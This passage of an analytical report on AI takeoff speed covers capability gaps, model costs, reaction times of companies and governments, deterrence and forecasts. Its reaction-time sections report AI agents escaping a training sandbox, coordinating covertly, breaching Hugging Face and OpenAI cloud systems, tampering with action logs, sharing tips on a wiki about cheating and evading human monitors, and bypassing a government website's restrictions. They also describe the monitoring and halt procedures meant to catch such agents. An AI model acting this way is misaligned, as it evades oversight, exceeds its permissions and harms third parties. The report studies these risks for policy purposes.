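| DeepSeek's own assessment, as CFR reports it | 3 to 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks, from AISI | About 5 months |
| The Last Ones, from AISI | More than 7 months |
| A broad set of benchmarks, from CAISI | About 8 months |

The longer estimates come from tests that DeepSeek did not choose, some of them private. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test of advanced science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private version of ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, V4 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

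Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, shows how much the choice of tests matters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It did much worse in tests by the two government institutes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

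Kimi K3's lag behind the strongest American models looks shorter when measured by its first success on The Last Ones than by its average performance on the same test. It completed the test once in ten attempts in July, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it averaged only 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. By July, the strongest American models were averaging 28.5 steps.

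Gaps in percent are harder to interpret than gaps in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's performance gap with the US at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

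As Fogelson and colleagues showed, such a gap can shrink just because both scores approach the maximum. Suppose the leader's odds of solving a task are always three times the follower's. When the follower scores 50 percent, the leader scores 75. When the follower scores 90 percent, the leader scores 96, and when the follower scores 97, the leader scores 99. The gap falls from 25 points to 2, even though the leader's odds are still three times the follower's.

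The leader also has to stay ahead of many followers at once. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of strong Chinese developers. If one Chinese developer falls behind, another may take its place, so China can stay close behind even if no single Chinese company does.

### Closed and open-weight models

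Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run. The best of them are currently Chinese, so the gap between closed and open models overlaps with the gap between the United States and China. The gap between closed and open models matters separately because anyone, even a project with little research of its own, can start from the best open model.

Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it identified the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples, which is a generous test. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. It measured an average capability gap of 8 points, which takes about seven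 months to close at 14 points a year.

AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind in hacking in mid-2026. It considers the seven-month figure less certain because that figure comes from only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Luck affects these comparisons too. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a given threshold is often one that scored unusually well by chance. If more closed models than open ones take a test, closed models have more chances of an early lucky score, which makes their lead look longer than it is.

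A more serious problem for anyone worried about a sudden takeoff is that these methods measure how long ago the leading models reached a follower's current level, rather than how far ahead they are now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but the measured gap would still have been 3.4 months if it had scored 90.

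If a frontrunner made a huge advance today, a backward-looking measure would add only one day to its lead tomorrow. The lead in months would reflect the size of the advance only gradually, as followers failed to match it. AISI similarly warns that its own finding that GLM-5.2 matches older models does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### How falling costs help followers

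A follower that cannot afford the best AI now may be able to afford the same ability fairly soon. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

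Other estimates of the fall in price vary widely. *The Price of Progress (2025)* cites one study that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold on two mathematics tests. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the decline and better software for the rest.

If the cost of running a given AI capability falls 13-fold a year, a follower with a hundredth of the frontrunner's budget could afford to run today's best capability in a little under two years. The human-level AI in Kokotajlo's scenario, which costs $10,000 per hour of thought, would cost about $770 an hour after one year and $60 after two. Even if only a government could afford to use an AI widely at first, others could soon afford to as well.

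Open models are already cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. But this partly compares new models with old ones. When CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a recent American model of similar ability, V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the test.

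Lower costs help a follower most when it needs to reach a fixed level of capability, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within about a year, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of capability. Lower costs help a follower much less when power depends on being ahead, because the frontrunner's costs fall too. It can run 13 times as many copies of last year's system on the same budget or move on to a better one. These figures cover the cost of using AI, not the cost of developing a frontier model.

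### Has automated research widened the gaps?

AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically all parts of the company. Google reports using it, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

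These figures come from the companies themselves and are hard to compare. Tadepalli points out that each company reports different statistics and that nobody knows whether these are the most useful ones for predicting an intelligence explosion. Writing code is also only part of research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

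The figure of 26 percent may therefore matter more than the 80. If 26 percent is treated as the share of research tasks that AI can do, Tadepalli's model caps research capacity at about 2.2 times that of the human staff alone, however much AI labour is available. That would be a substantial gain, but people would still limit the pace of research. Chan and colleagues likewise think productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they expect newer systems to be getting close.

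The measured gaps between developers have not consistently widened as automation has increased:

| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models on many tests, from Epoch AI | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Open and closed models in hacking, from AISI | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| American and Chinese scores, from Bloomberg Intelligence | 10 to 15 percent (average over the previous year) | 6 percent (June 2026) |

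CAISI's measurements show the United States widening its lead over China. But The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of a political agenda, notes that Artificial Analysis found a roughly constant gap. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on copying, rather than to automated research.

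The growth models predict a constant time lead if all developers automate at a similar rate. The capability lead can still grow if progress speeds up. A seven-month lead equals 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index when progress is 6 points a year, and about 8 points when it is 14 points a year.

It is also too early to expect a clear effect. The rise from 1 to 26 percent at Anthropic happened between March and August 2026, but Epoch AI's data on open models end in May. Models that benefited from this extra research may have appeared only in the autumn or may not be out yet. Differences in chips could also widen the gaps. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Chinese companies may therefore find it harder to run large numbers of AI researchers.

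### Models that outsiders cannot see

Public rankings compare released models, but companies use their models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, and reporting rules cover such internal use poorly. Epoch AI says that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates of the gap are too short.

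The delay between developing a model and releasing it can be as long as the measured lead. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released the version that Epoch AI tested on 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. If an American company holds a model back for four months and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, a measured lag of eight months is really about twelve. Followers may also have unreleased models, which would bring the real lag closer to the measured one.

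Companies also restrict what the public can do with the models they release. CAISI and AISI tested the American models' hacking ability with safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse much of this work. A rival judging from the public version could underestimate the ability available to the developer.

Releasing a model lets competitors imitate it. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, which can be much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the accusation. They could do so because Anthropic's safeguards would have kept Moonshot from seeing many examples of hacking. But a company with fewer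 chips, or one that had concentrated on other skills, might have got the same results without distillation.

If much of the followers' progress comes from distillation, the gaps are short partly because the leaders sell access to their models. A frontrunner that stopped selling access would cut off this help, but its followers could still catch up through their own research or by stealing the model.

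The rankings would also understate a frontrunner's lead if it withheld its models. Suppose a frontrunner with an eight-month lead stops releasing models but continues its research at the same pace, and its followers keep their pace without its help. Eight months later, they release models as good as its last public one. The rankings then show a tie, although the frontrunner is still eight months ahead.

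## Observed reaction times of companies, governments and rivals

A frontrunner that hides its best models also delays everyone else's response, because others have to notice an advance before they can agree on what it means, decide what to do, and do it. Arms control officials have long divided the process into similar steps. Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated collecting information, judging how much a violation would matter, and having countermeasures ready in time.

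Nobody has yet had to react to a takeoff, but several events of 2026 show how long some of these steps can take.

### Companies stopping their own AI

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the filters that kept its training environment off the internet and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

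OpenAI has since made the last step much faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt its job. That doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem or work out what it means. Under procedures that Fortune (2026) described in August, the monitoring tools have 30 minutes to raise an alert, and staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the run. So if everything works, OpenAI should be able to stop a model about an hour after it starts to misbehave.

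Making it safe to start again took longer. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. It needed that time to check its fixes and test them against deliberate attempts to get out. A pause of that length would use up little of a lead of several months, but it would take more than a third of a one-month takeoff.

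Earlier in the year, OpenAI had been slow to agree on what the evidence meant. In July, about 1,200 of its agents were supposed to work separately on hacking tests. Instead, as Chan and colleagues recount, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

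In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board but decided not to interfere or tell senior staff. The company stepped in only after an attack on its own systems on 19 July, seven or eight weeks later, and took another 30 days to announce a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI decided much faster in September, when the pause began on the day of the escape.

Companies can also disagree about what the evidence means. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued, a few days before OpenAI's August announcement, that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies may have been right about their own models. But an industry-wide pause would require them to agree, which could take much longer than stopping one company's computers.

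OpenAI improved its procedures because weaker models had escaped first. A gradual takeoff gives companies this kind of practice, but in a discrete takeoff the first model to escape might be the decisive one.

### Repairing software before attackers use the flaw

Fixing a problem in one company's computers is easier than fixing it in everyone's. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

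Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

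In this case, the first successful attacks came at most five days after the release of a fix. We can't tell from this case how long the developers needed to write the fixes or how long website owners took to install them. If an owner installs updates once a month, on a day unrelated to the release, there is a five in six chance that the site is still vulnerable after five days. The defenders did well partly because they used AI to find the flaws first, and partly because large organisations could protect themselves crudely by blocking some access to their systems.

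### Governments

The White House reacted to the summer's incidents with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, about ten weeks after the July attack on OpenAI's systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

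The one-page accord sets out four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so Gan predicts that it won't slow the race.

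The government therefore took ten weeks to get six companies to sign a voluntary statement. The companies still had to appoint the auditors and committees, and turning the four layers into law would take longer still. Those involved also disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

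The United States and China moved at a similar pace but agreed on less. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met again in November, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this. In two months, the two governments had opened a line of communication but had not settled a text that either side could check.

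United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have been far slower. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments haven't decided whether the rules will be binding, and that experts have two years to write them. Even if they finish on time, producing a text will have taken 15 years.

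Governments would probably act faster in an emergency than the UN talks suggest. The talks involve many states, some of which resist binding rules, and no disaster has forced them to agree. The 15 years is a better guide to how long a worldwide treaty takes when several powerful countries see little urgency.

### Comparing the reactions with three takeoffs

The next table gives each delay as a share of a takeoff lasting one month, eighteen months or ten years.

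| Reaction | Time | One-month takeoff | Eighteen-month takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops the model that escaped in September | Under 3 hours | 0.4 percent | 0.02 percent | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI makes its fixes and resumes training | 11 days | 37 percent | 2 percent | 0.3 percent |
| OpenAI intervenes after its staff first see the agents' message board | 7 to 8 weeks | Longer than the takeoff | About 10 percent | Over 1 percent |
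| The White House obtains a voluntary accord after the July attack | About 10 weeks | More than twice the takeoff | 13 percent | 2 percent |
| UN talks produce a text on autonomous weapons, if on schedule | 15 years | 180 times the takeoff | 10 times the takeoff | 1.5 times the takeoff |

In a one-month takeoff, a company would have far more time than it needed to stop its own systems, but a government could do little except use the powers and plans it already had. In an eighteen-month takeoff, a government would have time for an agreement like the accord and perhaps for emergency legislation. In a ten-year takeoff, it could do nearly everything except conclude a treaty on the UN's timetable.

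The eighteen-month column makes reacting in time look easier than it would be, because progress speeds up during the takeoff. In Gan's model of such a takeoff, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway and only about three more to cover the rest. A government that began a ten-week reaction at the halfway point would finish about three weeks before the takeoff ended.

These are also reactions to incidents that most people could ignore. A frightening enough event might make governments act much faster, as a war does. But a takeoff could slow them down, since they might be dealing with layoffs, cyberattacks and a confusing stream of new products at the same time.

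### Why noticing may take longest

In several of these cases, outsiders learned of events long after they happened. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a way for the others to continue. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, worked out what had happened and reported it.

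The Australian government waited even longer to hear about an incident. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a government health statistics website in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that OpenAI believes the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such behaviour.

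All these agents left traces on other people's computers. A model that only does research inside the company that built it would leave none, so most of the evidence of an intelligence explosion would be in the company's own records. Chan and colleagues note that where reporting rules cover such research, they don't specify what companies should measure.

Rules that start from a model's release would miss much of the time a company spends using the model internally. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, rather than the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, the government gets access after three. In a one-month takeoff, a company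 might not release the models that mattered until the takeoff was over, or might never release them.

To shorten the delay, Chan and colleagues want standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. The spending figures would help estimate the returns to research effort. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they decide to give AI systems a larger role.

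If companies reported every three months, an acceleration that began on a random day would go unreported for six weeks on average. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could go further and place independent auditors inside some companies, as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors. They also suggest having outsiders evaluate systems before a company uses them internally. Either measure would cut the delay to days, provided the outsiders understood what they saw.

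Their proposals for steering an intelligence explosion would mostly speed up decisions and action. Governments could set conditions in advance for continuing automated research, such as reliable monitoring or a limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They could work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs, require companies to run some systems on isolated networks, and develop tools to check whether countries and companies keep to agreements. They could also fund safety research and useful applications that the market neglects.

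A limit set in advance spares officials from arguing about what to do during the takeoff. But somebody has to choose the limit before knowing which capabilities will be dangerous, and a badly chosen one could stop harmless work or miss the decisive step. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except the one it favours.

To prepare, they recommend emergency plans for different kinds of AI crisis, war games, and careful use of AI within government so that officials can work faster. They also want legal limits on how governments use AI, access to capable systems for citizens who need to expose abuses, and better medical defences against biological attacks. Many of these take years to set up, so they would be of little use in a takeoff shorter than a few years unless governments had started beforehand.

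### Rivals that threaten to start again

If two rival states have agreed to pause AI research, each can threaten to resume as soon as it catches the other cheating. In Gan's model of such a pause, the leader has to discover a secret advance and restart before the follower catches up. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months a year later. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow after a year.

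Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides pause, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't discovered in time, and 1.0 if the pause collapses into a race. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the agreement. A slightly higher chance makes keeping the agreement the better choice. But a country that cheats anyway, perhaps because it values winning more than its rival supposed, would still succeed about two times in three.

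As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. With Gan's figures, the countries would no longer be willing to pay for enough inspection after 18.9 months. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if inspection cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The figures are invented for illustration, but they suggest that longer agreements might not hold, such as the five-year pause by the United States and China proposed in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

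### Deterrence by sabotage

Without an agreement, a follower might take the more drastic step of threatening sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres.

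They think rivals would have reason to act whether or not the project was likely to succeed. If the leading state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. They believe the threat of sabotage already restrains the major powers, since AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and open them to more outside scrutiny.

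The threat works only if a rival can see the project advancing and has time to act. In a one-month takeoff, an attacker that had already broken into the data centre's computers might spoil a training run within hours, but it would first have to learn that the takeoff had begun. Automated research can run on chips a company already has, so satellites might show nothing unusual. A state that expected so little warning would be tempted to attack early, on suspicion alone.

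Sabotage is more plausible in an eighteen-month takeoff. Spies would have time to learn what was happening, and the two governments could exchange threats and perhaps reach a deal. A ten-year takeoff would allow even more time but offer no obvious moment to strike, because each new system would be a little better than the last and few governments would risk war over a small improvement. The leading state could meanwhile spread its computers over more sites and protect them better.

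A discrete takeoff would be difficult to deter at any length, because rivals would have nothing to react to until the jump had happened.

Large computing sites may be hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that outsiders can detect sites with computing power equal to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but this figure comes from a single analysis, and little research has examined deliberate concealment. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI. To learn that, rivals would need spies or the kind of access that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. A state trying to dominate the others would have little reason to grant that access.

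Critics can also point to the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider preparing cyberattacks on data centres a manageable technical task, but think agreeing on thresholds and signalling intentions is much harder. A state might mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance, or treat a cyberattack as the start of a war. Clear warnings and remote data centres would reduce the danger, but only if both sides agreed on the thresholds.

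States may also decide not to carry out their threats. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They could reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat than one more nuclear power, and that the United States could still deter China with its much larger arsenal. A follower facing a decisive AI might have no comparable deterrent, and would then be more willing to take risks.

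### Would nuclear weapons still deter an AI leader?

Several followers have nuclear weapons. A state with much better AI could be far ahead in hacking, drones and economic output and still be unable to safely conquer a country that might destroy its cities in return. Hendrycks and colleagues call such an advantage "subnuclear dominance". For a full "strategic monopoly", the leader would also have to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.

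They suggest that AI might do that by making submarines visible, locating mobile missile launchers, deceiving an enemy's commanders or making missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

The leader's defences would need to be almost perfect, however. Suppose a rival can still launch 500 warheads, and each has the same independent chance of getting through. If the defences stop 99 percent, five get through on average. At 99.9 percent, there is still a 39 percent chance that at least one does. To be 99 percent sure of stopping them all, the defences could miss only about one warhead in 50,000. The leader also couldn't test the whole system against a real attack, so even a very intelligent AI might be unable to guarantee that it would work.

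To find submarines and shoot down missiles, a leader would also have to build sensors, satellites and interceptors. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments and new supply chains take time. A leader is therefore unlikely to complete a defence during a one-month takeoff. It would probably have to rely on hacking or deception, which it could try at once. A rival could make those harder by keeping its nuclear forces off computer networks. In a ten-year takeoff, the leader could build a great deal, but the rival would have time to build more missiles and find new ways to hide them.

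Nuclear deterrence seems to me a strong objection to the idea that a lead of a few months would allow outright conquest.

Nuclear deterrence is weaker against slower forms of domination. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war because a rival has taken over its export markets, bribed its politicians or broken into its computers, and an AI leader might get most of what it wanted that way. Nuclear weapons also can't protect a country from a company or faction within it, and they don't protect the many states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

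They may even make a takeoff more dangerous. A government that expects to lose its deterrent within months might put its missiles on higher alert, or threaten nuclear war to stop the leading project while it still can. But a government confident of keeping its deterrent has less reason to sabotage data centres.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to expect more time than the speed of AI research suggests. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on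 open-ended ones.

If institutions are slow to adopt new technology, a takeoff that lasts months inside a laboratory could take years to change hospitals, courts and armies, and governments could react during those years. Armies and factories took a long time to make full use of electricity, which supports this view.

The best reply is that some threats don't depend on institutions changing. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. Suppose a vaccine takes two months to design and another six to produce and administer. An AI that designs it in a day shortens the response only from eight months to about six. If infections double every five days, they grow about a thousandfold in the first 50 days.

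Chan and colleagues think defenders have a better chance against hacking, because AI can speed up both the attack and the repair. The PHP case partly supports this, since AI helped defenders find the flaws first. But many website owners still install fixes by hand, so people who depend on the slowest owners wait longest for protection.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutional reform to address such threats, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Chan and colleagues recommend similar preparation. The two groups disagree more about how much time there is. Slow institutions protect the public from changes that need its cooperation, such as a hospital's switch to AI doctors, but they offer little protection against an attacker who needs nobody's permission, or against a frontrunner that has to reorganise only itself to use its AI for research.

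## Forecasts of takeoff speed and the value of acting early

Several groups have forecast how long a takeoff will last, and therefore how much time there will be to react, but few of their forecasts cover the same stretch of progress.

### Models of how long it will take

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model in which AI speeds up its own development. He estimated how much effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20 percent of tasks to doing all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that in Davidson's model, automating tasks adds to research on software and chips, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more tasks. Under his preferred assumptions, AI took about three years to go from 20 to 100 percent.

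If the gap is 10,000-fold, compute that grows fourfold a year would take 6.6 years to cross it. If better algorithms add another threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and crosses the gap in 3.7 years. Crossing it in three years requires average growth of about 22-fold a year, so AI's own contribution has to raise the rate from 12-fold to 22-fold.

Davidson's three years end roughly when takeoff begins, when AI can do everything people can. He thought superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year, though he didn't claim his model described that stage well. The model's original date for human-level AI was 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

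The AI Futures Project's own model has three stages. The first estimates when an "automated coder" could replace a company's whole programming staff. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research and may reach superintelligence. The project defines this as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the typical professional.

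The length of the last stage depends heavily on whether better research taste makes up for the growing difficulty of new ideas. With the project's median settings in December 2025, it didn't, and each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20 percent longer than the one before if only taste improved. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last, and in 17 percent it took at most about 70 percent as long, as in the older model behind *AI 2027*.

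If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months when each is 30 percent shorter than the last, and almost nine years when each is 20 percent longer. The project's simulations show faster growth than the second figure suggests because they also include a growing supply of chips.

The model gave a 26 percent chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 percent within three years. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who built it, raised these to 30 and 60 percent. He made the second change mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and manufacturing chips. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026), he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

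The 18-month takeoff in Gan's race model comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's set of proposals for regulation. The paper offers the figure "for the sake of example", as something that outside risk assessors might estimate, not as the project's own forecast. That takeoff ends with AI that beats top human experts, which is short of superintelligence. The project's actual forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, according to Gan, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

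| Source | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI can do 20 percent of tasks | AI can do all of them | About 3 years |
| Example from the AI Futures Project | Automated coder | AI that beats top experts | 18 months |
| The project's forecasts, as Gan reports them | Automated coder | AI that beats top experts | Medians of 9 to 18 months |
| Lifland, on AXRP | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median of 2 years |

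Subtracting one median forecast date from another can badly overstate the length of a takeoff. Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and for AI that beats top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. This happens because the coder could arrive very late and the next stage could last very long. Suppose the coder is equally likely to arrive in 2, 6 or 12 years, and the next stage is equally likely to last 1, 2 or 10 years. The median length of the next stage is two years, but the median end date across the nine combinations is 12 years away, six years after the coder's median arrival.

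In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to account for the time developers need to train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms, which lowered its estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. The project also clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed the companies down and takeoff took longer as a result, that would not show the forecasts were wrong.

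### What AI researchers expect

Surveys cover more people but provide less information about speed. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. That is consistent with a takeoff of either days or two decades, so it hardly helps us choose between them.

A more recent study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities, who were divided about the feedback that could make a takeoff fast. The study describes an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then develops still more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". This wording combines two claims, and a researcher could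 accept one and reject the other. "Faster" suggests that each doubling takes less time than the one before, but in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. The sample is also too small to estimate what researchers in general believe.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). In its best-known results, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for AI that could fully automate every occupation. The 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the question. It can't be read as a slow takeoff, because a machine that is better at every task should also be able to do every job.

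### How much weight the forecasts can bear

In an April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute had all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. They take this as a real signal, but they also found that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and too little independent testing of its most influential models. Both problems are worse for takeoff speed. Forecasters can at least compare their predictions about programming with each new AI model, but nobody has seen any part of a takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence.

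Even the forecasts of dates are unstable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a researcher counted 33 adjustable parameters in the AI Futures Project's model and found that changing just one could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049.

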